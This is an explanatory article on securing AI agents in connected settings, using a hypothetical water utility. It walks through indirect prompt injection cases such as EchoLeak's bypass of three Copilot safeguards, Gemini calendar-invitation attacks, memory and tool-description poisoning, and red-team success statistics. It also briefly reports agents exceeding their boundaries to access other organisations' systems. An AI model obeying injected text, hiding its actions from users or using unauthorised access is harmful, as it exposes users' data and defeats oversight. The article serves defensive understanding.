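# Cybersecurity of AI systems in connected environments: attacks, remediation and mandatory incident reporting

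## What is there to attack in a connected AI system?

AI security is the branch of cybersecurity that deals with how people manipulate, disable or steal from machine-learning systems, and what operators can do about it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 100-2 E2025), dates early known examples to 1988 and 2004. The 2004 work was about getting past spam filters. For a long time, the typical target was a model that took one input and returned one answer, such as a label for a picture.

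Companies now connect models to much more than that. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, and a tool is any program or service the agent can operate, such as email or a database. An agent reads text from strangers, holds passwords and takes actions, so it has a large attack surface. The attack surface is all the points where an attacker can influence the system or take something from it. After an attack, the operator has to search these points and make repairs, and any incident report has to describe them.

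A hypothetical water utility uses an AI agent as a maintenance assistant. The assistant reads suppliers' emails and pump sensor logs, and it can open work orders for repair crews, but it cannot start or stop a pump. The utility rents the underlying language model from a vendor.

### From training data to pumps

Language models are trained on text, much of it from the public internet. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would ideally be trained on 11 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nobody can check that much text by eye, and in most cases no single organisation controls all of it. This makes it possible for an attacker to plant material in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves, which is called data poisoning.

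Training on the text produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others, including the utility's vendor, keep them on their own servers and sell access.

The operator then adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions in plain language that the software places before everything else the model reads. The utility's system prompt might list which faults count as urgent. When more material is needed, the software searches a store of documents and copies relevant passages into the model's input, a process usually called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppliers' emails and pump manuals reach the assistant this way, and so do emails from anyone else who can write to the mailbox. This makes the mailbox an obvious place for prompt injection,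 which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes from earlier steps or sessions. A false entry can outlast the session it arrived in. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) worked with 23 experts to determine what a report on a compromised agent should contain. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, they recommend that it cover reads and writes to memory, because investigators can find tampering there.

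To use its tools, an agent needs credentials, the secret keys or tokens that prove its identity to other services. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six government agencies from five countries, warns that attackers can steal credentials that organisations never change, share among several agents or protect poorly. Attackers can also reach the model through its tools, because whatever a tool returns goes back to the model as text and can contain instructions. They can even exploit the short description that tells a model what a tool is for, since models pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

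A connected AI system relies on a good deal of ordinary computing. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) define its supply chain as including data sources, weights, the code that links the model and tools, the hardware, the cloud provider and the channels that deliver updates. They worry that one corrupted component can expose many otherwise unconnected organisations. Agents can depend on each other in a similar way. If agent A fully trusts agent B, a compromise of B can spread to A.

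An AI system's connections may extend to physical equipment. The computers that monitor or control this equipment are called operational technology (OT). Engineers commonly sort OT by the Purdue model, whose levels run from sensors and valves at level 0, through controllers and control rooms, to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Language models typically work at the top two levels, using data from the levels below, while small predictive models run at lower levels, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies. The agencies encourage designs in which the OT network pushes data out, so that the AI system has no standing connection into that network. They also advise, almost without reservation, against letting language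 models make safety decisions in OT environments.

The invented utility follows this advice. Its control network sends a copy of the sensor logs to the office network every hour, and the assistant reads the copy. An attacker who takes over the assistant therefore has no network path to a pump, but can still use the assistant to influence the repair crew.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

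Security specialists classify harm to a system or its data by which of three properties it damages. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see information. Integrity means that nobody has altered data or the system's behaviour without permission. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. An event that damages any of these properties is a security incident.

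For a model, confidentiality covers the weights, the training data, the system prompt and every document or database the model can read. Vassilev and colleagues group all of this under "privacy", as is common in the research field. The term can confuse newcomers, since stolen weights need not involve anyone's personal data.

Integrity is harder to define, because an attacker who changes the input can make a model produce the output they want even when the weights on the server are exactly those the developer released. NIST therefore defines an integrity violation by its result. A violation has occurred when someone has forced a system to perform badly against its intended purpose and to produce output that suits the attacker. An operator who verifies that no file has changed has checked only part of the system's integrity.

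Threats to availability include ordinary outages and attacks that keep a model busy with pointless work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners use the term "sponge" attacks for those that use up computing power, memory or calls to other services.

For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the restrictions an owner has placed on a model's output. The attacker here is often the system's user, and the person harmed may have no connection to the system.

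### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

The NIST report separates predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers, from generative AI, which produces text, images and the like. Within each it classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen (training or deployment), by the attacker's goal, by what the attacker can control, and by how much the attacker knows. The main classes look like this, with the goals simplified:

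| Class of attack | Stage | Usual goal | Access the attacker needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training | Integrity or availability | Some of the training data | Spammers send millions of emails so that a filter learns to let their later mail through |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training, then deployment | Integrity or misuse | Training data and later inputs | A phrase planted in training data later switches off a model's refusals |
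| Model poisoning | Training | Integrity or availability | The model itself | A supplier offers a ready-made model with hidden malicious behaviour |
| Evasion | Deployment | Integrity | The input | Stickers on a road sign make a vision model misread it |
| Energy-latency attack | Deployment | Availability | Queries | Inputs take far more computation than normal ones |
| Membership inference | Deployment | Privacy | Queries | An attacker learns that a person's record was in a study of a rare disease |
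| Model extraction | Deployment | Privacy | Queries | A customer studies a rented model's answers and builds a near-equivalent |
| Direct prompting | Deployment | Misuse, privacy or integrity | Queries | A user gets a chatbot to play a character that ignores its restrictions |
| Indirect prompt injection | Deployment | Any of the above | A document or web page that the model will read | An email gets a mail assistant to forward private messages |

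Within each class, attackers differ in how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and its settings; a black-box attacker sees only the model's answers; a gray-box attacker has partial knowledge. Even black-box attackers can fool a classifier, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to do so. Attacks also transfer between models, so an attacker can develop a hostile input on a model with public weights, then try it on a closed one. Keeping weights secret therefore protects the vendor's property better than it protects the model from manipulation.

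### Three differences from ordinary software

A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Databases once had a comparable weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and a poorly written program runs it. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains that programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats the contents of the field as an instruction. A language model has no such separation, because software joins the system prompt, the user's question and the supplier's email into one text, and the model predicts what comes next.

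Vassilev and colleagues describe this as a flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agrees that the two are similar but thinks the comparison could mislead defenders, because the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* argues that current defences try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that inherently has none. It suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted helper that an outsider can steer into misusing its authority. The NCSC's description seems more useful for planning, since it directs attention to how much authority the model has.

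A model's behaviour is also learned, and nobody can read it from code. When an ordinary program misbehaves, a programmer can look for the faulty line, but a model's weights contain no such lines. Vassilev and colleagues note that organisations may be unable to audit weights for vulnerabilities as they often can with open-source software. Widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the formal proofs of security under stated conditions that often come with modern cryptography, and many defences are in use simply because they appear to work. CISA and its partners list harder troubleshooting and longer recovery among the practical consequences for industrial plants.

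Finally, the same input can produce different outputs, because a language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens and the software usually picks among them with some randomness. A passed test is therefore weaker evidence that the system is secure. Suppose a hostile email succeeds against the assistant 1% of the time. A tester who tries it ten times will probably see it fail every time, but an attacker who sends it 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

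The variation compounds with agents because each step depends on the one before. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that agents assemble tools, data sources and other agents while they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. Investigators may be unable to recreate them.

### Weaknesses that have nothing to do with AI

Many AI systems are as vulnerable to stolen passwords, exposed servers, unpatched software and excessive permissions as any other system. In their NIST list, Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave such attacks to existing cybersecurity taxonomies, so an organisation that works only from that list will miss them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners treat AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and want organisations to secure them within their existing frameworks.

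The agencies illustrate the point with a hypothetical procurement agent. A company gives the agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits its privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action carries the agent's identity. A conventional program with the same permissions and the same careless review would have been nearly as good a target, though the agent's readiness to act on a well-phrased request makes the attacker's job easier.

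The limited evidence suggests that attackers prefer simple methods. Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies in which attackers overwhelmingly chose phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise over sophisticated attacks optimised against a model. Attacks on the model itself can also be simple. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. The studies cited by Pustozerova and colleagues date from 2023 and 2024, before companies deployed agents widely, so they may understate how attractive prompt injection has become, since it requires no mathematics and about as little effort as phishing.

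### Security and safety

Pustozerova and colleagues define security as protecting an AI system from malicious outsiders, and safety as protecting outsiders from the system. Engineers in industrial plants use "safety" more narrowly. CISA and its partners always use it to mean physical safety, such as keeping a dam or a wastewater plant from hurting people.

Security and safety investigators usually ask different questions. Security investigators assume that someone attacked the system's operator, and they ask who got in and through which flaw. In a safety investigation there may be no attacker, and investigators ask what the system did and whom it hurt.

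An incident involving an AI agent can be both a security incident and a safety failure. Pustozerova and colleagues point to recent incidents in which agents from the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded their intended boundaries and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. For the affected organisation, this is a security incident like any other. For the developer, it is a safety failure because its own product did the damage, even if no outsider tampered with it. Investigators who look only for a malicious person behind the intrusion may find none, but if they treat it purely as a fault in a model, they may forget that another company has to replace stolen credentials and clean its network.

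### The water utility's attack surface

The utility's assistant raises both kinds of concern because people act on what it writes. Thapa and colleagues construct a similar scenario for an electricity grid. Someone corrupts a source from which a maintenance assistant retrieves documents, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. A hurried operator accepts it because it looks procedurally correct, and other tools then reuse the bad information. An attack taxonomy has a name for each of these steps, but Thapa and colleagues argue that the names do not explain how the steps combine to cause a failure of the whole system. The table below therefore follows the path of an attack as far as the crews and pumps.

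| Part | At the water utility | How an attacker could reach it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text that the vendor collected | Publish material that the vendor later collects | Integrity: hidden misbehaviour, possibly for every customer of the vendor |
| Model weights | A file on the vendor's servers | Break into the vendor | Confidentiality: the vendor loses its model. Integrity: an altered model reaches the utility |
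| System prompt | Rules on which faults are urgent | Coax the assistant into repeating it, or steal an administrator's password and edit it | Confidentiality: outsiders learn the rules. Integrity: urgent faults drop down the list |
| Retrieved documents | Suppliers' emails and pump manuals | Send an email, or take over a supplier's account | Integrity: the assistant opens a false work order or ignores a real fault |
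| Sensor logs | Hourly copies from the control network | Tamper with a sensor or with the copying | Integrity: the assistant misjudges the state of a pump |
| Memory | Notes on each pump's repair history | Get a false note stored by way of an email | Integrity: the error returns in later sessions |
| Tools and credentials | Accounts for the mailbox and the work-order system | Steal the access token | Confidentiality: suppliers' correspondence leaks. Integrity: work orders appear in the assistant's name |
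| Servers | The vendor's cloud and the utility's own machines | Exploit unpatched software, or flood the service with requests | Availability: the assistant stops. Confidentiality: stored conversations leak |
| Other agents | A scheduling agent that assigns crews to work orders | Feed it false work orders through the assistant | Availability: crews go to the wrong site while real faults wait |
| Physical equipment | Pumps and valves | Mislead a crew with a false work order | Availability and physical safety: a healthy pump goes out of service, or a failing one keeps running |

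The utility can repair only some of this itself. It can replace a stolen token, clear the memory or rewrite the system prompt on the day it finds a problem, but the training data and the weights belong to the vendor, and the utility cannot inspect either. The difficulty of an attack also varies greatly between rows. An attacker has to break into a technology company to reach the weights, but can reach the retrieved documents by sending one email to an address that the utility gives its suppliers.

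## How can text that an AI agent reads take control of it?

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in an email, web page or other content that a model reads while working for somebody else. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the chat window. The indirect form does not require access to that window, so a stranger can attack an assistant that only a company's staff can use.

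*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of indirect prompt injection. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues compared a model that processes retrieved text to a computer that runs code from an unknown source. They tested such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on applications they had built with GPT-4. They found that text on a web page could redirect Bing Chat when a user had the page open in the Edge browser, even if the user could not see the text.

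### How an injection works

An attacker might email the address that the hypothetical water utility gives its suppliers. The message appears to be about spare parts but includes a passage that reads like an internal instruction to take a healthy pump out of service. Nobody has to open the email, because when an employee later asks the assistant what needs doing, the software searches the mailbox and copies the message into the model's input with everything else.

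The model then predicts how the text should continue. Developers train models to give priority to the system prompt and the user, but this only makes a model less likely to follow a stranger's instruction. If the attack works, the model calls the work-order tool. The work-order system receives a well-formed request from an account with permission to make it, and opens the order.

According to Greshake and colleagues, attackers can also place the text in web pages that a search will turn up, in code that programmers share, or in snippets that a careless user copies and pastes into a chatbot. A short injection can also direct the model to fetch a longer one. The attacker may not need to spell out every step, since a model given a general goal can often work out the searches and tool calls itself.

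To steal information, an attacker must also get the data out of the system. An agent that can send email or open web addresses can transmit the data. A chat window that displays images can also leak it, because the program requests each image from a web address, and that address can include the stolen text.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found such a path in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. The flaw became known as EchoLeak, and its public vulnerability identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

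Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. An outside attacker sends an employee an email that looks like normal business correspondence. When the employee later asks Copilot about, say, a confidential project, Copilot's search picks up the email alongside internal documents. Instructions in the email lead the model to put the most sensitive details it has found into the address of an image. The employee's program requests the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker. The instructions also tell Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee sees at most what looks like a broken image.

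The full attack had to bypass three Microsoft safeguards. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but Aim Security worded the email as a request to its human reader. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The chat window blocked images from unapproved addresses, but the approved list included a Teams service that would fetch content from elsewhere on request.

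Security researchers call this kind of attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email or follow a link. The victim does have to use Copilot for a task that brings the email into its search results. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar Copilot flaw from February 2024, which Microsoft fixed that July. There, Copilot put the stolen data in a link, and no data was sent until the user clicked it.

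Copilot searches with the employee's permissions, so an attacker could in principle have obtained any email or file that the employee could read. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft reported no exploitation against customers, and the only known thefts were the researchers' own demonstrations. Reddy and Gujral therefore go a little far in calling EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being weaponised to steal data from a production system.

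Microsoft made initial repairs by April 2025 and completed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The public advisory and Aim Security's research followed on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip certain links and images from outside content, and report that Microsoft added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. These changes block routes into and out of the system, but the model still cannot reliably recognise when an instruction comes from an outsider.

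In June 2025, researchers reported a related flaw, ShadowLeak, which affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The agent runs on OpenAI's servers and sent the stolen data from there, so the theft might leave no trace in the user's browser or on the employer's network. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August. Pustozerova and colleagues list further flaws with 2026 CVE numbers, including ShareLeak in Microsoft's Copilot Studio.

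### Why the cure for SQL injection does not work here

The NCSC objects to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection because a fix like Microsoft's leaves the underlying weakness in place. David C, one of its technical directors, made this argument in the blog post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025).

Programmers largely solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which work for every possible input. A developer can check each query in a program and know when all of them have been fixed.

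A developer has nothing equivalent to check in a language model. The developer can label a supplier's email as data, train the model to ignore instructions in it, or screen it for suspicious phrases. These measures make a successful attack less likely but do not rule it out. Screening for known phrases is especially weak, because an attacker can reword the request.

David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever find a full solution to prompt injection. He therefore advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. An organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not have a good use for a language model. SQL injection peaked around 2010, by which time many websites depended on databases, and a decade of breaches led to better defaults. He worries that a similar wave of breaches could follow now that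 companies are putting generative AI into most of their products.

His argument is about the model itself and does not rule out strict limits around the model, such as withholding powerful tools whenever it processes email from strangers.

### Calendar invitations and a smart home

The potential damage grows with the number of things an assistant can operate. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Google's Gemini assistant, covering its web application, its mobile application and Google Assistant. They used only their own accounts and delivered their instructions through calendar invitations, emails and shared documents.

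In the invitation attacks, the instructions were in the title of a meeting, which the assistant read when the user asked about upcoming events. Depending on the instructions, it then insulted the user, recommended an investment or deleted an appointment. Other instructions made it turn on the boiler or the lights, or open the windows, in the user's home. On Android phones it could also open other apps, and the researchers got it to join a Zoom meeting that streamed video of the user.

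Gemini uses a main model to plan the work and separate agents to handle the calendar, home devices and so on. The smart-home attacks had to reach the home agent through the calendar agent, which had no access to the windows. Google had arranged that only the main model could start another agent, and that each agent's working context stayed private. But the calendar agent still passed its output, including the meeting title, to the main model. The title contained an instruction for the main model to wait until the user said something like "thanks" and then call the home agent.

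Nassi and colleagues adapted a risk-assessment standard from the car industry and rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. Their likelihood score, on a scale from 0 to 3, averages six factors such as the equipment and expertise an attacker needs. Most of the attacks score 2.5, because they require a laptop, a graduate's computing skills, the victim's email address and less than a day's preparation. The score therefore reflects how easy an attack is to launch and doesn't measure how often it works.

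The invitation also has to reach the calendar. Users can set Google Calendar to add invitations only from known senders, though the researchers expect most people to keep the default setting. They told Google about the attacks in February 2025. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in a response that the researchers printed at its request, although they had sent it videos of all 14 attacks. Google also said it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of injections.

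### Poisoned memory, tool descriptions and other agents

The instructions in a malicious calendar invitation may take effect again whenever the user asks about calendar events, according to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which divides the attack into the stages of a conventional malware campaign. This happens only if the assistant retrieves that invitation, and deleting it would end the problem.

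Memory poisoning removes this dependence. The injected text causes the assistant to save a note in its long-term memory, and the software supplies that note to the model in later sessions, even after someone deletes the original email. Greshake and colleagues described the possibility in 2023. Nassi and colleagues give the example of a saved note that makes Gemini always recommend a particular investment. They did not repeat the experiment because an earlier blog post had demonstrated memory poisoning against Gemini's web application. Such a note can be hard to trace because it may look like a preference the user once expressed. At the water utility, an attacker might plant a note that a certain pump's vibration alarms are always false.

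Attackers can also control an agent through tool descriptions, which are usually written by the tool's supplier. A dishonest supplier can add instructions about a different tool, for example to include extra information whenever the agent sends a message. The model reads these instructions even if it never calls the supplier's tool. A user who sees only the tool's name in a menu is unlikely to notice them, and the supplier may be able to change the description after the operator has approved it.

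Injected instructions can also pass between agents, as the smart-home attacks showed. If the utility's maintenance assistant copies an injected instruction from an email into a work order, the scheduling agent treats it as trusted input. Greshake and colleagues warned that an assistant that both reads and sends email could spread an injection like a computer worm. Cohen and colleagues have since built such a worm, Morris-II, as a demonstration.

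### How often do attacks succeed?

Most public data on success rates come from red-teaming competitions, in which organisers pay people to attack systems with permission. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents based on 22 models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. An attempt succeeded if it made the agent violate its policies, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and no model withstood every attack.

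Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. Contestants could make several attempts in a session, so the success rate per attempt was lower. Across both kinds of attack, contestants succeeded in 12.7% of sessions and about 3.4% of attempts.

Prompt injection is much more likely to succeed when attackers can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been about 99%. It is probably lower because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, and repetition doesn't help much with those.

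Gray Swan held a competition on indirect injection, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse 271,588 attempts by 464 contestants against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

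Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for attacks of this type, because the contestants saw the whole conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely know that much. The concealment rule, however, lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also met the concealment test. The 16% figure matters more to the water utility, because a false work order can send a crew to the wrong pump whether or not the assistant mentions it. The contestants also controlled only one piece of outside content, such as an email, file or web page, so the results provide little evidence about poisoned memory or tool descriptions.

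The attacks often worked on more than one model. Those that beat Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the sampled attacks that beat Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a similar pattern among 1,433 winning attacks from another competition. The trick that got a fake approval past an expenses agent also inflated an order placed by a supply agent, so giving an agent a narrow job does little to protect it.

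Buying a more capable model doesn't reliably help either. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes that the models in the 2026 study differed sharply in how vulnerable they were, but more capable models weren't consistently less vulnerable. In separate tests, CAISI found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones, and got some of the DeepSeek models to send phishing emails and run malware.

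Newer models do much better on some tests. The system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety document that Anthropic published in July 2026, reports results from a test that replayed attacks from a red-teaming competition. According to TechFeed, the test contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI helped to develop it. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 5.5% for its predecessor Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic stands to benefit from this comparison, and it warns in the system card that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security.

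Anthropic therefore also used attackers who refine their methods. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts per scenario. The browser test used attacks from professional red-teamers and allowed ten attempts per scenario. The table gives the results without additional safeguards and with the models' extended thinking switched on. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success.

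| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%; 7 of 40 | 2.25%; 4 of 14 | 0.93%; 9 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%; 8 of 40 | 0.82%; 4 of 14 | 29.7%; 71 of 129 |

Claude Opus 5 resisted more than 99% of the attack attempts in coding, yet the attacker succeeded at least once in about a third of the scenarios. A model's score in one setting is also a poor predictor of its score in another. Claude Mythos 5 was among the most resistant models in coding and nearly the least resistant in a browser. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most resistant in the browser but did worse than Opus 5 on the replayed attacks, where the attack success rate against Sonnet 5 was 5.9% within 15 attempts. The coding figures may overstate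 the resistance of all four models, because Anthropic's attacker had practised on an earlier set of models.

Outsiders have less information about other developers' models. In 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents for several models and found that OpenAI had published one injection test for GPT-5.5. The test used known attacks and produced a single score. Google's documents for its Gemini 3 models contained no injection tests.

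## How far can prompt injection be prevented?

Developers have made prompt injection much less likely to succeed, but nobody has found a way to rule it out for an agent that has to act on what strangers write. Some defences try to detect attacks, using either the model itself or a separate filter. Others limit what the model can do when an attack does deceive it.

### Recognising an attack

The simplest defence is to change the prompt. In spotlighting, software adds markers that separate outside text from trusted instructions. Microsoft combines it with a detection service called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. In sandwiching, the software repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model keeps following it. Developers can also train a model to ignore sample attacks, or use a smaller model to screen all input.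 A few researchers have tried traps, in which software tells a model to repeat a secret word while it reads a document. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the software treats the document as hostile.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences of these kinds. Most had stopped nearly every attack in their designers' own tests, but those tests usually used a fixed list of known attacks or an automated attack not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attackers, who study a defence and keep changing their approach until they break it. In the automated tests, a program proposed attack texts, scored the results and refined the texts. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition.

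The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Some of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent encounters planted injections while doing simulated office tasks. The benchmark's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a training-based defence, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. On a selected subset of the tests, the program succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

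Many of the winning texts looked like ordinary office procedure. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail. At the hypothetical water utility, a request to take a pump out of service while a seal is replaced might be worded identically whether it came from an attacker or from the company that makes the seals.

The conditions favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power. In the filter tests, the attacking program could also see the filter's confidence score, which a stranger emailing the utility could not. The percentages come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. A few of the defences were meant to stop misbehaving users rather than injections. Still, several of the researchers work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have little to gain from showing that such defences fail. Nasr and colleagues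 think filters are still worth having because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

Training agents on more attacks may not help prevent prompt injection. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack.

### The best rates in 2026

Developers of the leading models report far lower rates. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for the Gray Swan benchmark of replayed attacks, on which a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's additional safeguards were presumably on in that test,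 since attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios without them.

OpenAI published more detail about GPT-5.6 in August 2026 than it had about GPT-5.5. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attacks on the Sol version, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Indirect attacks succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time, depending on the version. The direct rate is a poor guide to the risk for an agent that reads email. Neither figure is comparable with Anthropic's, because the two companies used different attacks and simulated environments.

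All of these are the developers' own numbers, whereas outside contestants produced the lowest rate in Dziemian and colleagues' study, 0.5% per attempt.

How well a model resists prompt injection depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Anthropic's safeguards lowered this chance only to 57.1%.

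Safeguards worked better in Anthropic's browser tests with an adaptive attacker, where 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on its own, 7.6% with an older set of safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set. Even so, OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low success rate protects an operator only if attackers can't try often. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. All of k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

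1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1% and k = 100, this comes to about 63%. A defence that reduces p to 0.1% lowers the figure to about 10%, but an attacker can raise it back to about 63% by sending 1,000 emails instead of 100.

Real attempts are not independent. The table compares the formula with rates Anthropic reported, as quoted by Schneier on Security, The Decoder and VentureBeat.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported |
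|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, replayed attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, replayed attacks | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula gives too high a figure in every row, probably because some tasks are harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time on half of an agent's tasks and never on the other half. The average success rate is 1%, from which the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at a task. The actual chance is about 87% for the vulnerable half and zero for the rest, or about 43% overall. The attempts may also be too similar to count as separate tests. Zorz warns that a large collection of successful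 attacks may contain many copies of one attack, and a model that resists one copy will probably resist the others.

The risk can also be higher than the formula predicts, because an attacker can learn from each failure and concentrate on the tasks that turn out to be vulnerable. It can be lower if an operator is watching for failed attempts and blocks the sender. The formula is therefore a rough guide to how fast risk grows, and a developer who wants to know the risk after 200 attempts has to run a test with 200 attempts.

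### Limiting what a deceived model can do

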